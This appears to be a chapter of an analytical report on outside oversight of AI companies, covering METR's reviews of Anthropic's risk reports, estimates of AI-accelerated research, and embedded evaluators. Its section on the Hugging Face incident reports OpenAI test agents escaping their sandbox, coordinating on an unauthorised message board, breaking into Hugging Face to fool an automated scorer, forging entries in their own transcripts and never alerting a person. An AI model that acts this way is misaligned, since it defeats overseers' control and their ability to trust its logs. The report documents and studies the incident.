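In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in another Anthropic report, the Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic argued in that section that Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

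Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small to provide much evidence about the level of risk. For example, if a company surveys 15 employees and none of them thinks a model could do a colleague's job, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 20% by the Wilson method used earlier for the fire doors. Up to one in five of all its staff might therefore think the model could.

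METR also wanted more detailed answer options. If employees can say only whether a model could replace a researcher, they would give the same answer for a model that triples researchers' productivity as for one that doesn't help at all. METR criticised the survey's framing too, which can influence the answers, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even a large, careful survey would measure only what employees believe about a model, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

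Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". In a sample of 15 this would barely change the percentage, but the person who did not answer might have said "yes", and a single "yes" could matter a good deal if the company's argument is that nobody on its staff sees a danger.

METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the period before full automation. AI might greatly speed up AI research while people still direct all of it. Dangerous abilities could then arrive sooner than the company had prepared for, even if every employee could truthfully say the model couldn't replace them.

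METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but more evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated R&D in any of them. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, because users who had automated valuable research might keep quiet about it, although it is hard to believe that all of them would.

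Readers could wrongly conclude that the self-report passed if they see only that METR agreed with Anthropic, or that the model was dangerous if they see only that the evidence was inadequate. Press accounts of the Defense Department's uncertified computer systems made a similar mistake.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said in a statement reproduced by the newsletter writer thezvi that the company had had models of this class in February, the same month as the risk report. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 could therefore be correct without covering the risk from the most capable models Anthropic was using.

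### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because models now got nearly full marks on its best tests.

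Anthropic also disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier rating as a result. It deserves credit for admitting this. METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated R&D, so they could not have caught the mistake. An outside review of one part of a risk report is little evidence that the rest is accurate.

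Anthropic said that AI assistance had significantly sped up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe it was working twice as fast as it would have without AI.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors, had the power to request an external review of the report but, as thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not done so. A review requested by the trust would be more independent than one requested by the company's managers, because the managers could not choose a lenient reviewer or leave out an awkward section. According to a heading in one of thezvi's later posts, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. If that is a fair summary, METR reached much the same verdict as in May.

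### Measuring the speed-up from inside

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's AI research, a question it had accused the company of overlooking in the spring. METR's staff carried out the investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They were concerned that a large acceleration could suddenly produce extreme and risky abilities.

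*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's description of what it saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human help.) Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcounts, records of how much code staff had written, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Some particularly sensitive subjects were off limits, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. METR needed their expertise, but relying on it meant that Anthropic employees helped to prepare the evidence about their own company.

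Several different figures for the speed-up were in circulation by then, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic, August risk report | Speed of research with AI and without it |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up estimated in September |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth in test scores, without the newest unreleased models |
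| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Growth in test scores since October 2025 and before it |
| About 2 (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | METR | Its overall judgement of progress in October 2026 and in March 2024 to October 2025 |
| About 12 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | Their own productivity with AI and without it |

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed. A single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The index combines many tests and estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, which puts models from different years on one scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic's version includes some of the company's private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

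METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 15 points a year, a factor of 1.9 would mean they were now rising by about 28 points a year. At that rate, METR wrote, Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one.

The result depends on where the earlier period ends. When Mythos Preview was its newest model, Anthropic calculated a factor of 1.86 if growth sped up with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it sped up one model later, with Opus 4.6. The difference is this large because a short recent period contains few models, so a single very good one can make the line much steeper. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would therefore be too narrow if METR or Anthropic had picked October 2025 because the scores appeared to turn upwards there. METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range and is the more sensible figure to rely on.

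### Models the public had not seen

Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration came from models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR received scores for three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October 2026.

With the newer models on the chart, thezvi argues, progress can no longer be interpreted as a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. That interpretation was reasonable for someone who looked only at the public models. The newer models are also the reason METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (a system card is a technical report that accompanies a model's release). METR had included data from new, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto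 freno a la IA* (2026).

The clearest benefit of METR's access is that outsiders learned the trend had continued into the autumn, which they could not have learned from published documents. Anthropic was not necessarily misleading anyone with the lower figure, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

### How much of it was due to AI

Faster progress at Anthropic could have causes other than AI, such as more computers, more researchers or better ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

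This estimate is closer to Anthropic's August claim than the headlines suggested. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times its old rate. Anthropic would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 divided by 1.2), which is consistent with its statement that it had not yet reached a factor of two. METR was also describing October, when Anthropic had newer models than in August. The two accounts may still conflict, because METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI alone having doubled the pace, but the published figures do not establish a conflict.

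Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had said about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. To its credit, METR was as sceptical of these answers, which supported its own conclusion, as it had been of Anthropic's survey in May. METR had also surveyed 349 technical workers about early 2026 models, and they typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted that even these gains were as large as reported.

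Even accurate answers would not mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the project takes 54% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. So a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for Anthropic could both be real, although nobody has shown that they are.

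METR found that people still did most of the directing. Anthropic's staff told it that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully independent work would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. Given those changes, METR probably still lacked some of the information it needed.

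### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

METR said its estimate could be wrong in either direction, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful models had become. It could be too high if METR had given too little weight to causes other than AI.

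The choice of tests is another reason the estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks with answers that a computer or another model can mark, and AI companies find it easier to train models on those tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. This is a serious limitation because a large part of research is deciding which experiments are worth running, which is messy work.

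The earlier rate might also have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress was 20% higher than its record before October 2025 suggests, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, which is still a large acceleration. The normal rate would have to be nearly twice the recorded rate for the acceleration to disappear, so doubts about its size and cause are more plausible than doubts about whether it happened.

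There is some reason to trust METR's judgement here. Its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, because research usually gets harder as it advances, but most of those who worked on the project changed their minds. They still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and METR said so in its report.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, while METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table describing, as far as it could, the important evidence it could not discuss.

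Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

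His argument is plausible, because anyone explaining why a company's research has sped up will end up describing its best methods. It is also convenient, because it would justify hiding nearly any evidence about the speed of AI research. Readers cannot tell how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor, though METR could. In 2025 METR had publicly endorsed the much smaller redactions in the pilot report, but this time it said that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

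METR was especially uneasy because much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. METR could vouch for a redacted page that simply recorded a fact, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit this evidence together. Another competent team might have looked at the same material and settled on 1.4 or 2.5. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, whereas Gujarat's engineering colleges could repeat the auditors' readings and did so.

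Anthropic may have had motives both to exaggerate the finding and to play it down. Scripps News reported that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might well like to hear that its technology was improving twice as fast. But Amodei had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and the finding made his own company look as though it was speeding up. METR's right to publish its conclusions gave some protection against both motives, because Anthropic could not change the verdict, though it could decide how much of the supporting evidence readers would see.

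thezvi suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would be closer to GAO's position, since GAO can go to court when an agency withholds records. Members of Congress could also ask a second team of experts to examine the hidden evidence without publishing it, which would deal with McCandlish's concern about competitors. METR had no power to do either.

### What Anthropic has to do next

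METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings, but those findings may matter under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing serious risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though this was her personal reading of the report and the policy. Anthropic wrote the threshold and also decides whether it has crossed it.

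McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. He said the METR investigation was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company.

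If that analysis gives a figure close to METR's, the agreement will only modestly support them, because both figures will rest on Anthropic's data and largely on Anthropic's index. A clear statement about the threshold would be more informative, because outsiders could then compare what the company does next with what its policy requires.

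## The Hugging Face attack: OpenAI's account and the outside investigations

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned dangers that had not yet caused harm, but in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to explain a real incident. It was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by running software) could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but hundreds of them got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and copied some of its private code and data. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

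### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced this in a post headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

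OpenAI therefore published quickly, about a day after it made the connection, but it took much longer to notice the problem. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned something else the agents were doing. Even a company that promptly reports every incident it knows about can leave out the ones it has not noticed.

OpenAI gave more details on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Two full reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, and a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, is 91 (Fortune, 2026).

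### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, and Hjalmar Wijk is a colleague of Cotra's at METR.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with outside lawyers and experts including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood |
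| Events covered | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Access | OpenAI's systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and interviews with nine researchers |
| Time | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI, plus writing and revision |
| Payment | OpenAI employed or hired the investigators | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
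| Publication | OpenAI decided | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |

OpenAI asked for the outside investigation and chose the dates it would cover. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to it. They also agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

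OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the experimental model. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators could still say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe it, and they reported that it had not.

Wijk and colleagues also changed some of their report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted they had worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. Their frankness is reassuring, but it also confirms that an unpaid assessor can feel pressure if its access depends on the company's goodwill.

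### What four more days revealed

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, and they tested whether the set was complete. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, so the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

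OpenAI then gathered a much larger set of transcripts, using a simple search the investigators could understand, and invited them back a third time. This time they matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. By the Wilson method used for the fire doors, the share for all messages was probably between 95% and nearly 100%. Unlike the hospital's auditor, the investigators had a second record, the message board, to check the transcripts against.

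The larger set also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had forged some entries in their own transcripts, making it look as if a command had produced a different result. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained forgeries. All the forgeries the investigators noticed were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. If the investigators had stopped after two days as planned, they would probably have missed the forgeries.

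The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. Another company's model would not have had this conflict of interest, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model process its confidential data.

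### What the agents were trying to do

The two reports agree on most of the basic facts. Both attribute the attack mainly to the experimental model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Both say that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Neither report found much sign that agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks.

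This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI used their findings in its own report. Hugging Face's records are a more independent source, but they cover only what happened on its side.

The outside report is more informative about how the agents behaved as a group. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

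The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check their method.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 of the agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. This supports the outside account only moderately, because an AI model sorted the agents, the investigators had no time to check the results carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent's written reasoning may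 also leave out some of what influenced it.

Hiding the answers better would help if agents were only looking for them, but it would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to trick the scorer. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents also tried to trick the scorer.

A less noticed disagreement is about whether the agents' forgeries affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed did. But Wijk and colleagues found forged results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and assumed that a grader would read transcripts like these. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or that the transcripts still showed the agents preparing the forgeries. This matters because OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident depend heavily on monitoring what agents do and write.

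### Warnings OpenAI missed

Only OpenAI's report examines the company's failings, because the outside investigators had agreed not to. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of a shared piece of software. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

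OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. Similarly, Boeing employees who knew about problems with MCAS did not tell the FAA. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

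OpenAI also attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The behaviour behind the attack was not unusual, though its scale may have been. OpenAI's researchers told the outside investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI also found that during one training run its experimental model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to use, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

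OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its account, which reveals more than the outside report about the causes of the incident and the missed warnings. But nobody independent has checked its more reassuring claims, such as that OpenAI's new monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Outside investigators could test that claim by running the system on the July transcripts, and on a large set of ordinary ones to see whether it raises many false alarms.

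### METR's proposal for finding the cause

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also examine the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

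The Hugging Face investigation answered many of the questions in the first group but none in the second. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents did from transcripts of the incident and interviews with staff. To find the cause, they would also need transcripts from training and records of what the training rewarded. In one example from OpenAI's report, an agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. An investigator who saw only the July transcripts would not know that training had rewarded cheating.

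One objection to such investigations is the time they take. METR accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, and the limited one at OpenAI already took up the time of nine researchers while the company was still dealing with the incident. METR answers that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first. Developers could then reserve full investigations for the most serious incidents.

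Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because the second group of questions is about training methods, which companies guard closely. Investigators can see confidential material without publishing it, as they did at OpenAI, but that leaves readers in the same position as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. An investigation of training would probably involve heavier redactions than an investigation of the agents' actions.

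A company may also worry that a frank report will be used against it in court. OpenAI said that its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were hired to assist its lawyers, which can help a company keep findings out of court. METR and Redwood's findings were public, and California sued OpenAI less than three months later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says the complaint refers to about 1,200 and 700 agents, which matches the figures in the outside report.

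The outside report has also helped OpenAI, which cited it in response to the lawsuit as evidence of openness. Refusing an investigation would not have prevented a lawsuit, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. One compromise would be a law that kept investigators' conclusions out of court but allowed the underlying records as evidence. Without some such protection, lawyers will probably advise companies not to let outsiders look for root causes.

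### The lawsuit and the other incidents

OpenAI's August report described one incident and some of the events that led to it. More incidents have become public since. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that agents had escaped their controls, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had discovered the escapes. On 16 September OpenAI published a new disclosure framework, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain".

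California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the lawsuit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. His office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the alleged incidents include unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims.

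If the figure of 80 is right, the public had received a detailed account of only a small part of the problem. But the number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. The count could include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a government database. It also came from OpenAI, which failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face at the time, so it could be too low if the company missed other incidents.

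The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's own chronology supports the allegation about ignored or missed signs. Whether the attack was entirely foreseeable is more debatable, because the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, though they had used another unknown flaw to take over the same software less than two weeks before they escaped again in July. The complaint also states that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That omits the internal alert of 19 July, which OpenAI says led it to contact Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

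The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. The independent report shows some openness, but it does little to answer the main allegations because OpenAI had agreed with METR and Redwood that they would not assess its safeguards.

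Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask for a list of the 80 incidents showing when OpenAI's staff first noticed each one and when they told the organisations affected. Outsiders could then work out how many incidents OpenAI knew about but had not disclosed when it published its August report.

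## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. This was unusual because outsiders had mostly tested AI models from a distance, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessors, outsiders who work within a company for a period and have access to its internal systems or staff.

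### Publishing with OpenAI's approval

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms outside testers worked under before these promises. Testers signed nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they wrote before they could publish it. OpenAI said the review was meant to protect confidential information and check facts. Extracts from its contracts define confidential information to include the output of any unreleased model, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract itself. A tester might therefore have been unable to publish a finding or to quote the clause that prevented it. OpenAI reduced the secrecy around the contract terms by publishing the extracts.

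OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, in cash or in free use of its models, though some declined. It said that payment never depended on the results, but this rules out only the most direct kind of pressure on testers.

METR worked under similar terms when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before releasing it, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR examined the method and did not assess the model as a whole. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one only partly addressed.

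METR had recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding that a model's dangerous abilities were "High", the level the tests were meant to detect. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not tell METR what they were. METR could therefore help improve the measurement but could not check whether OpenAI had judged the result fairly.

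OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, though METR said its conclusions did not change. The edit was small, but it denied readers the kind of comparison between drafts that METR later published for Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR negotiated better terms for an early 2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave it access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also provided unpublished information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote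 a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could use, and then wrote a public report about all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. According to METR's redaction statement, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

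A company could also leave the pilot without a public announcement before it approved the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed but cannot tell whether a fifth left because it disliked METR's findings. The option to leave could also have influenced the reports on the companies that stayed, because METR had to keep each company willing to continue until the company gave its approval.

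METR said that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that this had affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Assessors show ordinary caution when they leave out claims they cannot defend. Readers lose more when assessors avoid comparisons, because they might reasonably want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents best. The World Bank's evaluators, by contrast, publish a rating for every project. METR stood by its conclusions and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

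### The September pledges

Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to embed independent assessors at Anthropic. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment. CNBC (2026) notes that these promises did not specify who would pay the assessors, what they could see or whom they would report to.

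On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to answer some of those questions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions.

1. Assessors should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
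2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Assessors should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against assessors for unflattering findings, and assessors should have funding that will survive such findings.
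5. Assessors should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

None of these conditions requires a company to act on a finding, but access to the board would at least bring it to people who could. The signatories include the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as leaders of organisations that assess AI models and would benefit if companies accepted the conditions. That interest does not make the conditions unreasonable, since most of them match protections that INTOSAI has long recommended for national audit offices.

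The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, wrote a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent assessments. It includes a checklist on which assessors disclose their access and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes one such disclosure, by the nonprofit SecureBio, which tested the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it got only four. According to the disclosure, the standard says independent assessments often need at least 20. Completing the checklist did not get SecureBio more time, but it gave readers a reason to expect less from the result.

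### Accenture at Anthropic

On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded assessor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will test models and safeguards, and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic described access "comparable to an employee's", which would let assessors watch training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and uses its models, and talk directly to staff. They could also check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments.

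Accenture has another business relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell AI services to large firms, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. If an assessment by Faculty damaged Claude's reputation, Accenture might find those services harder to sell. This financial interest seems to conflict directly with the open letter's first condition. NPR reports that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict, that Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and that Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

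Anthropic also pays Accenture for the assessments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better arrangement, and that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from governments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of assessment. Few nonprofits could match that, so a firm like Accenture may be able to provide staff faster than anyone else. But an investment of that size also makes the commercial relationship worth more to both companies.

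The arrangement could become more independent as other assessors join. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to announce more assessors. Anthropic was also discussing a pilot with METR that METR would fund itself.

Anthropic kept some influence over the text of other outside assessments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR received no payment for assessing whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final wording.

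### OpenAI's trial and its four assessors

OpenAI had tried embedding outside assessors before Altman made his pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

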